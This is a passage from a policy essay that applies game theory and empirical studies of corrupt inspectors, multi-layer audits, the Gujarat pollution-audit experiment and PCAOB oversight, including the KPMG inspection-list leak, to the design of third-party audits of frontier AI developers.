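The solution is to stop making each punishment bigger than the last. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proved that a simple scheme of punishments can sustain any outcome in these games that an elaborate one can. A simple scheme has one punishment for each player, whatever that player did wrong. With *n* players it needs only *n* + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for each possible offender. If an offender resists his punishment, the others restart it. Under this scheme, each player must act against whoever last failed in a duty, including a duty to act against another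 player.

The three audit firms can use this instruction. Suppose δ is 0.9 and acting against a firm means shutting it out for the next five periods, during which it earns nothing. Each of the other two firms loses 0.1 per period in joint work while it is shut out.

- If A skips its checks, it saves 1 now and then loses 0.4 a period for five periods, which is worth about 1.47 today. A does better to check.
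- If A skips anyway, helping to shut it out costs B about 0.41. If B refuses, B becomes the firm that last failed and loses about 1.47. Even if B also skips its own checks while it is refusing, and so saves 1, it loses 0.47 on balance. B does better to act against A.
- If B refuses anyway, A comes back in, and A and C must shut out B. Their sums are the same as B's were.

The sums would be the same even at the fiftieth level, so three firms and one instruction replace the endless series of enforcers. The previous section's statute gave a similar instruction to its forty officials, who all had to punish one another's failures, but nothing in it showed whether they would gain by obeying. Here each firm does gain by obeying, provided that it expects the other two to obey as well.

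Fudenberg and Maskin's general result has exceptions when there are three or more players. It relies on giving punishers a small reward afterwards, which is possible only if the players' payoffs can differ. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender. Auditors would be in a similar position if the public could not tell them apart and a scandal at one firm ruined them all.

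Abreu's result concerns games in which the players move at the same time in each period. Mailath, Nocke and White found in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that the result can fail when players move in turn, and that the punishment may then have to depend on what the offender did as well as who the offender was. An auditor usually acts after the developer, and an attorney general after the auditor, so a real chain of enforcement may need more detailed instructions for responding to violations.

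### Breaches that nobody sees

Punishing takes effort, and everyone benefits whether they help or not, so people who would never break a rule themselves may still leave its enforcement to others. C, for example, would prefer B to do all the work of shutting out A. Social scientists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving it with *metanorms*, which are norms of punishing people who see a breach but don't punish it.

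Axelrod tested the idea in a simulation with 20 agents. An agent that broke the norm gained 3 points and took 1 point from each of the others. Any agent that saw the breach could give up 2 points to make the offender lose 9. Agents with high scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes. Agents that punished offenders tended to fall behind those that didn't, so punishment died out and breaches spread. Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents punish those that had failed to punish a breach, with the same point losses for punisher and punished. The norm survived in all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations.

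Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated Axelrod's experiment with far more computing power, running the version with metanorms 1,000 times for a million generations each. The norm was usually in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When nearly everyone obeys, the few remaining breaches are ones that hardly anyone can see. An agent that sees one can safely ignore it, because other agents are unlikely to notice. Agents gradually stop punishing, and by the time breaches become common again, too few are willing to act.

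Surprisingly, the norm did better when breaking it was more tempting. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from a breach from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because regular breaches let agents keep catching non-punishers. The result also depends on Axelrod's assumption that agents who readily punish offenders are equally ready to punish non-punishers, which is often untrue of people. When Galan and Izquierdo made punishing a non-punisher a tenth as harmful to both the punisher and the punished, which they thought more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly.

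A model of 20 agents with two character traits each is too simple to forecast how real regulators will behave. But the mechanism is plausible for AI auditing, where serious breaches may be rare and well hidden. An auditor could go years without finding one, and its supervisor could not easily tell whether it was still looking. The supervisor might check by planting errors in some of the records and seeing whether the auditor reports them.

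The audit firms' sums give an idea of how much visibility matters. Go back to the version in which checking collapses for ever, and suppose that a skipped check comes to light only with probability *q*. Skipping still saves 1, but the firm now puts its future income at risk only with probability *q*. It will keep checking if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.4*q*).

If every skipped check is discovered, this gives a minimum δ of 0.71. The minimum rises to 0.83 if half are discovered and to 0.98 if one in twenty is. In that last case, even a firm that discounts the future at 3% a year will cheat.

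### Enforcers who agree not to enforce

So far each firm has considered cheating alone, but all three could also agree to stop checking. If the customers cannot tell, each firm earns 1.4 a period instead of 0.4, and none has a reason to complain about the others. Nash equilibrium does not rule this out, since it only requires that no player can gain by departing alone. Fudenberg and Maskin simplify their proofs by letting everyone ignore a breach that several players commit at once, but such breaches may be the most worrying case for a regulator.

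Worse, the firms can use the same instruction to protect their conspiracy, by redefining the duty as keeping quiet and shutting out any firm that talks to a customer or a journalist. Benoît and Krishna (1996) write in their survey of such results that the set of possible equilibrium outcomes is typically "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about the future. Repetition can therefore sustain either honest auditing or a cartel of auditors who approve everything.

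A circle of enforcers therefore needs people outside it who can see what it does and who lose if it fails. In the example, these outsiders are the customers, whose willingness to stop paying kept the arrangement working. In Hurwicz's corrupt agency, they were the officials who ran the sting. Mutual review among the bodies that accredit auditors would also need such outsiders if all its members earned more by being lenient.

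### Enforcement as a shared expectation

Even without a conspiracy, the firms might never start checking, because nobody enforcing is also an equilibrium. If each firm expects the others not to check, customers pay nothing for the seals, and a firm that checked alone would lose 1 a period.

The economist Basu, in *The republic of beliefs*, treats this as a general truth about law. A new law changes behaviour only if the people who enforce it act differently because of it, and they are players with choices of their own. The usual account, in which a law changes behaviour by attaching a fine to an act, leaves out those choices. Basu illustrates this in a set of lecture slides with a game between two citizens and an officer. The numbers are the payoffs to the first citizen, the second citizen and the officer, in that order.

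| | Officer does nothing | Officer fines offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Both citizens obey | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| First obeys, second does not | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Neither obeys | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the officer fines offenders and one citizen obeys, the other does best to obey too, for a payoff of 7 instead of 6. If both obey, the officer does best to keep the fines in place, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. So obedience with enforcement is an equilibrium. But if neither citizen obeys, the officer does better to do nothing, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and each citizen then does better to keep disobeying. So disobedience without enforcement is also an equilibrium under the same law. The officer is better off in this lawless case, so we can't count on the officer to end it.

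Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, take this argument to its limit. Passing a law changes neither what people can physically do nor the physical consequences of their actions. The true game therefore has the same equilibria before and after, and a statute is *cheap talk*, the game theorists' term for a message that affects results only through what people expect. One of their examples is a Connecticut law against the sale and use of contraceptives, which shops openly ignored and officials did not enforce. Another is the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when the US Constitution guaranteed due process but the courts behaved as if a different law were in force. The argument assumes that people care only about physical outcomes. Mailath and colleagues accept that a law can also work through guilt, and Hurwicz's intervenors are people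 who feel such guilt.

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea on 288 students in Kosovo, where trust in the courts was very low. One student played an official, who could demand a bribe for a service that another, playing a citizen, was entitled to. In one version, discovery automatically led to punishment for the official, while the citizen had immunity and got the bribe back. Officials demanded fewer bribes in this version than when both sides were punishable. Dasgupta and Radoniqi then added a judge, who could do the official a favour that made discovery much less likely. Bribe demands returned to about their original level, even though the judge's pay did not depend on granting the favour.

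The result fits the theory, since honest and corrupt judging were both equilibria and the students apparently expected the corrupt one. But the experiment did not measure their beliefs directly. Running it somewhere with trusted courts would help show whether the students were drawing on their experience of Kosovo or simply reacting to the judge's freedom to be lenient.

Myerson argues that when several equilibria are possible, people settle on a *focal point*, an outcome they choose because each expects the others to choose it. Anyone can write a rival constitution, but people know which one everybody else treats as binding. Focal points can be arbitrary. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game in which each wanted the other to back down but both did badly if neither did. A message pointing to one equilibrium tended to produce it,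 even when the players could see that a random mechanical process had chosen the message. So a law can change behaviour simply by changing what people expect of one another, although a two-player laboratory game is very different from a dispute with an AI company.

People must also agree on what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast study legal orders in which no central authority can impose sanctions, so ordinary people punish offenders, for example by refusing to deal with them. They argue that such punishment needs a shared scheme for deciding what is punishable, and an institution that can spell the scheme out. Without a shared scheme, B may shut out A for skipping a check, while C thinks A did nothing wrong and shuts out B for punishing A. This is a practical reason for AI audits to have precise standards. If two competent auditors can disagree about whether a developer departed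 from its safety framework, nobody can be sure which of them has failed in a duty.

These expectations have not yet formed in Illinois. The first compulsory audits are not due until 2028, so no developer has seen how the attorney general responds to an unfavourable report. The response to the first serious one may affect later behaviour more than the size of the fine, because developers and auditors will use it to guess how the attorney general will treat later reports.

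## How much another layer of checking adds

Even a supervisor who takes bribes, adopts the industry's point of view, or misses things is usually better than none, but sometimes only very slightly.

### A corrupt official and her corrupt supervisor

Suppose the commissioner in the invented state catches a developer that has skipped a test, and the fine is now $100,000. Any bribe below $100,000 would leave both of them better off than if she reported the developer, because then it would pay the fine and she would get nothing extra. Economists often assume that two equally strong bargainers split the gain from a deal equally, which here gives a bribe of $50,000.

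Suppose also that the commissioner catches one skipped test in five. Skipping a test would cost the developer $20,000 on average if she were honest, but it costs $10,000 because she takes bribes. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) explain that bribery weakens deterrence because the offender pays less than the fine. An auditor who writes a lenient report in the hope of a renewed contract is making a similar deal, even if no one pays a cash bribe.

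The state could appoint a supervisor to catch the commissioner taking bribes. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) pointed out in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that a commissioner who takes a bribe may have to bribe her supervisor in turn, and that she will allow for this when she bargains with the developer. Earlier models had left out this recursion.

Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, works out the size of the effect. Let *f* be the developer's fine, *g* the commissioner's penalty for taking a bribe, and *q* the probability that the supervisor finds out. Nobody checks the supervisor, so he settles for *g*/2. Taking a bribe therefore costs the commissioner *qg*/2 on average, and an equal split of what remains gives a bribe of

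*t* = *f*/2 + *qg*/4.

If both penalties are $100,000 and the supervisor catches one bribe in five, the developer pays the commissioner a $55,000 bribe, and skipping a test costs the developer $11,000 on average. Bribery had lowered the expected penalty by $10,000, and the supervisor restores $1,000 of that.

The supervisor's dishonesty is only part of the problem, because even an incorruptible one who caught one bribe in five would miss the other four. He would raise the commissioner's price to $60,000 and the developer's average cost to $12,000.

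The same calculation works for any number of levels. If there is a third corrupt official, above the supervisor, skipping a test costs the developer $11,100 on average. With an endless series of such officials, it costs about $11,111. So the regress of enforcement does no harm in this model, but adding more levels barely raises the average cost of skipping a test.

Other changes do much more than another layer of checking. Suppose the commissioner's penalty for taking a bribe is raised above $1 million. Her corrupt supervisor will then charge more than $500,000 to keep quiet when he catches her, which costs her more than $100,000 on average. The developer won't pay her that much to avoid a $100,000 fine, so she reports the developer. But few officials could pay such a penalty, and Mishra notes that dismissal may be the only punishment available, in which case the penalty *g* is the official's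 future salary.

Alternatively, the state could promise the commissioner $60,000 for every breach she reports. She would then refuse any smaller bribe. Even without a supervisor, the bribe would rise to $80,000 and the developer's average cost to $16,000. The state would never have to pay the reward, because the bribe would be worth more to her. In a long chain, the reward can be even smaller. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998), which deals with income tax, concludes that a small reward can stop a large leak, because each official generally gets only a small fraction of the bribes.

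Rewards can also tempt officials to accuse the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcer may threaten to frame someone to extort money, and Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, warns that commissions might encourage officials to report too much. An AI auditor paid on commission could threaten a developer over an ambiguous sentence in its safety framework.

### Watching the official or watching the developer

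The state could instead send the second official to inspect the developer. Suppose he visits after the commissioner, also catches one skipped test in five, and also takes bribes. His price is $50,000. The commissioner now has to settle for $45,000, because paying her no longer guarantees that the developer gets away with it. But the developer has two chances of having to pay, so skipping a test costs it

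0.2 × $45,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $19,000

on average. The same corrupt official therefore adds $9,000 to the expected penalty if he watches the developer, and only $1,000 if he watches the commissioner.

Parallel inspection can even make officials honest. In one of Mishra's examples, the fine is 16, the reward for reporting is 8, and each of two inspectors catches three breaches in four. The first inspector to catch an offender could get a bribe of only 7.5, so she reports the breach and takes the reward. But the inspectors duplicate each other's work, and only one can collect the reward. When Mishra lets officials choose how hard to look, parallel inspection can cost less than using a supervisor but leave more breaches.

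Mishra also assumes that the two inspectors don't make a joint deal with the offender, and that each has an independent chance of finding the breach. The second assumption is doubtful for AI evaluators, even honest ones.

### Checkers who miss the same things

Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of breaches, and a report from any one of them is enough to expose a breach. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a breach 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

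If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss the same 10% of breaches. Each evaluator also misses one in nine of the remaining breaches, and the ones that all three miss this way make up about 0.1% of the total. Together they miss 10.1% of breaches, almost thirteen times as many as before.

| Number of evaluators | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, with a common blind spot |
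|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, the second evaluator is well worth adding, but the fourth catches almost no additional breaches. A worse fourth evaluator with different weaknesses would be far more useful. If it missed half of all breaches, independently of the other three, the share missed by all four would be 5.1%, down from 10.1% with three.

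Evaluators who use the same tests can miss the same problems. If they all check for help with nerve agents by asking the same published questions in English, none of them will discover that the model gives more help in Russian. Shared staff and training can have a similar effect, since people who learned the job at the same few laboratories may have the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like.

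The developer can also create a blind spot by giving every evaluator the same limited access. Suppose three evaluators each get a week with the same version of the model, through the same interface. None of them can find a problem that appears only in a later version or in the company's internal records. Hiring a fourth evaluator with the same access won't help find it, but letting one of the three see the records might.

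These percentages assume that breaches fall into the blind spot by chance. A developer that knows which tests the evaluators run can break the rules in ways that none of those tests cover, and its breaches may then go undetected nearly every time.

More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly accuses 5% of compliant developers, and their errors are independent, three evaluators will together wrongly accuse about 14%. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by acting only when at least two of the three agree. But then it would miss 10.4% of real breaches instead of 0.8%, even without a common blind spot.

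### Regulators who choose how hard to look

Officials choose how hard to look for breaches, and their pay affects that choice. Mishra found that an official who earns money only from breaches, through bribes or rewards, has no reason to look for them once they stop. In his model without a supervisor, breaches therefore never quite disappear.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem in a market where 50 private regulators check 50 AI companies on a government's behalf. A regulator can spend an extra 1 unit on good detection, which catches 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none.

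The companies compete to be first with a new AI capability. In the main example, an unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that would lose it the prize. An unsafe company that gets caught must slow down to half the safe speed. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they choose how to act, so they can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a good regulator.

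Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A *bounty* rewards a regulator for catching unsafe companies. Under *vigilant incentives*, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fail to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the paper's formulas give the following payoffs for regulators.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
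|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator never does better than a poor one. A bigger bounty would change that while companies were unsafe, but companies would then learn to act safely whenever their regulator was good, leaving it no unsafe companies to catch. Under vigilant incentives, a good regulator does better than a poor one in the last row, where good regulation changes what companies do.

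Bova and colleagues used *evolutionary game theory*, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new. They calculated how often each combination of behaviour would occur in the long run. With bounties, regulators still did poor work and companies remained unsafe in many cases where society would have preferred them to be safe. With vigilant incentives, regulators often improved and companies became safer. The improvement was incomplete, partly because a regulator that does poor work earns more once companies are safe out of habit.

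The 1998 tax paper similarly found that if auditors' bounties depend on the evasion they detect, no number of levels of auditors can keep reporting truthful in the long run. *Income tax evasion and bribe chains* (2000) found that rewards based on the tax collected can keep it truthful, and that the number of levels then makes no difference to truthfulness. AI safety has no obvious equivalent of tax revenue, which a government can count.

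Vigilant incentives have a demanding requirement of their own, because the government must find out about the unsafe companies that regulators missed. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability *m*, and that companies are safe only under a good regulator. For a payment of *g*, a good regulator earns *g* − 1 and a poor one earns *g*(1 − *m*), so being good pays only if

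*g* > 1/*m*.

If the government pays 1.2 times the extra cost of good detection, it must discover at least 83% of the failures. If it discovers only one in five, it must pay more than five times that cost. Bova and colleagues recognise that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently. They leave out collusion and don't let companies choose their regulator, although they expect that companies would pay more for a lenient one.

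### Users and journalists as the outside check

Users might be able to do some of the government's monitoring. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. The simulations include 100 of each.

In the simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and gains less, or even loses, from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 if users adopt its system, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. Regulators get 4 in funding when users adopt AI. In the version with low enforcement costs, they pay 0.5 for enforcement and another 0.5 when they punish a developer.

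In the basic model, if users adopt a safe system, a regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing the rules and 4 by doing nothing. A regulator always earns more by doing nothing, however severe the punishment for developers, because it doesn't affect the regulator's income. Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. This sometimes produced a cycle in which enforcement made developers safe, regulators relaxed enforcement, and developers became unsafe again.

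They then let users refuse AI whenever the regulator had a bad record. A regulator that did nothing now lost its funding, and the simulations could settle on trust, enforcement and safe development. But when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4, this outcome collapsed again. Users who insisted on good regulation could then miss out on AI systems that were worth having despite the risk.

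Users in the model have a lot of power that they may lack in reality. They know each regulator's record, and regulators lose money when users leave, which needn't be true of an agency with a fixed budget. A boycott also protects people only from risks that come with using the product. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still catch a virus that another person made with its help.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth group, the journalists and other commentators who tell users whether to trust an AI system. Commentators can pay for an investigation that ensures a correct recommendation, or save the money and risk being wrong. They gain or lose reputation depending on whether they are right. Users can follow the recommendation or refuse to adopt the system.

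Balabanova and colleagues first assumed that commentators were always honest. When the commentators investigated developers, users avoided unsafe products, and developers made safe ones even though regulators did nothing. When the commentators investigated regulators instead, enforcement and safe development were usually stable, but could fail if regulation was expensive.

Commentators with interests of their own were less dependable. If all users follow recommendations, investigation pays when

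*w*(*b* + *l*) > *k*,

where *w* is the chance that an uninvestigated recommendation is wrong, *b* the gain in reputation from being right, *l* the loss from being wrong, and *k* the cost of investigating. With *w* at one half, *b* at 5 and *l* at 1, an investigation is worth up to 3. When the reputational stakes were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. Each player received a description of the game and chose once, without communicating with the others. Effective regulation and safe development emerged under some conditions in these runs too. This is weak evidence about real regulators, because a model playing a regulator has no career to protect and no past dealings with the developer, and its choice may depend on the prompt's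 wording.

In all three papers, the last check works partly because of an assumption. One paper assumes that the government finds every failure, another that users know which regulators are good, and the third that a commentator's reputation depends on being right. The assumption about reputation seems especially doubtful for AI safety, where a commentator who wrongly calls a model safe may not be proved wrong for years, if ever.

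### When a further layer is worth its cost

A new layer deters a breach only if it makes that breach unprofitable. The commissioner's corrupt supervisor raised the expected penalty for skipping a test from $10,000 to $11,000, so he changes the developer's decision only when the gain from skipping is between those figures. The state could get the same result by giving the commissioner enough staff to catch 22% of skipped tests instead of 20%. The state should hire the staff if doing so costs less than the supervisor's salary.

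More layers also cannot make up for a fine that is too small. With the original $1 million fine and $30 million gain, even honest officials who caught every breach would not have deterred the developer.

In Mishra's model, adding a second level of checking is worthwhile only when the law cannot raise fines and rewards enough to make one official effective, and the breach does great harm. Frontier AI may well fit this description, since the Illinois fines are capped and the Act is meant to prevent catastrophes. But the second official must still have a fair chance of catching the first, and the first must have something substantial to lose.

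A layer of checking that deters nobody can still be worth having because it finds problems in time to fix them. Suppose one release in fifty has a serious hidden fault that would do $1 billion of damage, and two evaluators with the common blind spot described above have already checked each release. A third evaluator like them would prevent about $200,000 of expected damage per release. An evaluator who missed half of all faults, but independently of the first two, would prevent about $1.1 million. If each charges $500,000 per release, only the independent evaluator is worth hiring.

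If the Illinois legislators later want a second opinion, they could require the developer to hire another auditor, but both auditors might well see the same records and hope the developer hires them again. It would probably be better for the state to choose the second auditor and let that auditor request records the first never saw.

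## What happened when other industries checked their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat tried having someone other than the factory being audited choose the auditor, and a team of economists measured the result. American accounting and European product certification have overseen their auditors and certifiers for longer, and scandals in both show where such a system can fail.

### When the client chooses and pays

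An auditor needs both independence and competence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) defines independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, and competence as skill and experience in the kind of audit required. A former engineer at an AI company who still owns its shares may be highly competent to audit it, but isn't independent. A retired judge may be independent but unable to tell a good test of a model from a useless one. More training would help the judge, but it might make the engineer a worse auditor, because a skilled auditor who wants to please a client knows which problems they can ignore without anyone else noticing.

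An auditor is hard to keep honest when the company it audits both chooses and pays it. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but damaging report would end the contract, the firm would lose $10 million in revenue by issuing it.

Letting developers choose their auditors is a problem even if nobody is dishonest. Honest auditors differ in how strict they are, and a developer will tend to hire one who sincerely thinks its safety work is fine. Rules against gifts and shareholdings don't prevent this.

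### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure emissions in three seasons and report to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

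Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly put the other 233 under a new one for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

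- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

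The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

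The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the new-system plants jumped just when the accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay itself had an effect. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have caused the jump, though it is hard to think what. Paying for accuracy also avoids a weakness of bounties, because an auditor who invents a violation reports a reading further from the second one and earns less.

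Plants responded by polluting less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board's penalties gave only plants far over the limit reason to fear an honest report. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit.

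### Where the checking stopped in Gujarat

The colleges checked the auditors' readings of the plants, but no third team checked the colleges. The colleges could have invented their readings too, but apparently did not, and several facts help explain why. They were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they had no business to lose at the plants they visited. Their visits were unannounced, which left a plant little time to arrange anything. Their job was also narrow, since they only had to measure the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same spot and with the same equipment.

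The chain of enforcement also ended at the pollution control board, which could punish plants but faced no punishment itself for failing to act. Industry had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them. But the board did act on its own inspections. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth. If the board had never punished anyone, the auditors might still have become just as truthful, but the plants would have had no reason to clean up.

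The test lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They also estimated that the costs were roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefits roughly $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, without input from auditors or officials. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's own promoter assigns. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's is final. This makes the official the last checker but gives no reason to trust the official more than the auditor. The state pollution boards that must act on the reports are also short of staff. Mongabay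 India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect money from it.

### American accounting after Enron

Company accounts are a much larger test. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from it the year before, roughly half of it for consulting. The big accounting firms reviewed one another every three years under a scheme that the profession paid for. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its latest review, by Deloitte, had found its quality controls sound. The scheme was close to Hurwicz's circle of guards, but the firms had reasons to be lenient, because each could expect a rival to review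 it in turn and a scandal at one damaged the reputation of all.

Audit firms in the United States used to review each other. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put them under a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, sets standards and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. Audit firms pay the board registration and annual fees, but most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors do not choose the board's members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, appoints the members and approves the board's budget. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC can also dismiss members without proving misconduct.

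Audits are harder to repeat than smoke readings, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of quality. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB's inspectors from their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) limits its comparison to foreign auditors with clients on US stock exchanges, and compares those the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began.

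Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its work for clients not listed in the United States, whose audits the board does not oversee. The improvement went beyond the effect of expecting an inspection, which suggests that auditors changed their general habits and didn't just improve the files inspectors might open.

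Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether inspecting auditors made investors trust companies' figures more. If investors trust a company's figures, its share price should move more when profits differ from analysts' forecasts. After the board began inspecting the large audit firms, this response grew by almost 20% at American companies, compared with foreign companies on the same exchanges whose auditors the board had not yet inspected. The response also grew at clients of small audit firms as the board reached those firms over three years. The timing makes it less likely that another part of the 2002 law was responsible. Two of the three researchers had worked with the board as a research fellow and an adviser, though it did not fund the study. Investors' trust is only a proxy for audit quality, and the researchers do not weigh the benefit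 of the inspections against their cost.

### The stolen inspection lists

The board examines only a sample of each large firm's audits, so the firm must not know in advance which ones. An auditor with the list can tidy up the chosen files and neglect the rest, and the inspectors will report that the firm's audits are sound.

KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained the list. It had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a member of the board's staff, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, others, including an inspector who was still at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on newer plans. Senior people at the firm used the lists to review and improve the files the inspectors were about to open.

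The scheme came to light in early 2017, when a KPMG partner was told that one of her audits was on the list and reported it. The firm informed the authorities and dismissed several people. Federal prosecutors brought charges in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the scheme and over separate cheating by its staff on training exams.

The board was formally independent of KPMG. It had its own legal powers, and the SEC controlled its budget. But the firms its inspectors examined were also their obvious next employers, whereas the Gujarat colleges had no such job prospects to protect. Neither the board nor the SEC, which oversees it, discovered the leak itself. Both learned of it because someone inside KPMG spoke up.

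### The board in 2026

The PCAOB's recent history raises the opposite worry, that the body at the top might want less checking. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and a week later it appointed a new chairman and three other members. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, another of the big four. The new board has asked for comments on changing its inspections and public reports, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

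The SEC has also set up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors, and the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the main responsibility for punishing auditors may be moving there from the board. This would not necessarily weaken enforcement, because the board must keep its cases secret until they end, which gives firms a reason to drag them out, and the SEC has no such requirement. The board has not given up enforcement, and in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

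In August 2026 the PCAOB published its inspection results for the Big Four audit firms. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer at the board, calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fall is far too large to be chance. He suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report before it is published. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

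Kramer admits this is speculation. The firms had been improving for some years, and he thinks a fall to between 14% and 17% would have been believable. He also asks whether Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant, another former Ernst & Young partner, recused themselves from decisions about their old firm, but offers no evidence that either of them interfered.

His suspicion may well be wrong, but outsiders have no good way to find out, because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. Either better auditors or softer inspectors could produce a falling rate of deficiencies. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings could distinguish between these explanations. For company accounts, the nearest equivalent is the number of companies that later have to correct their figures, which may take years to rise.

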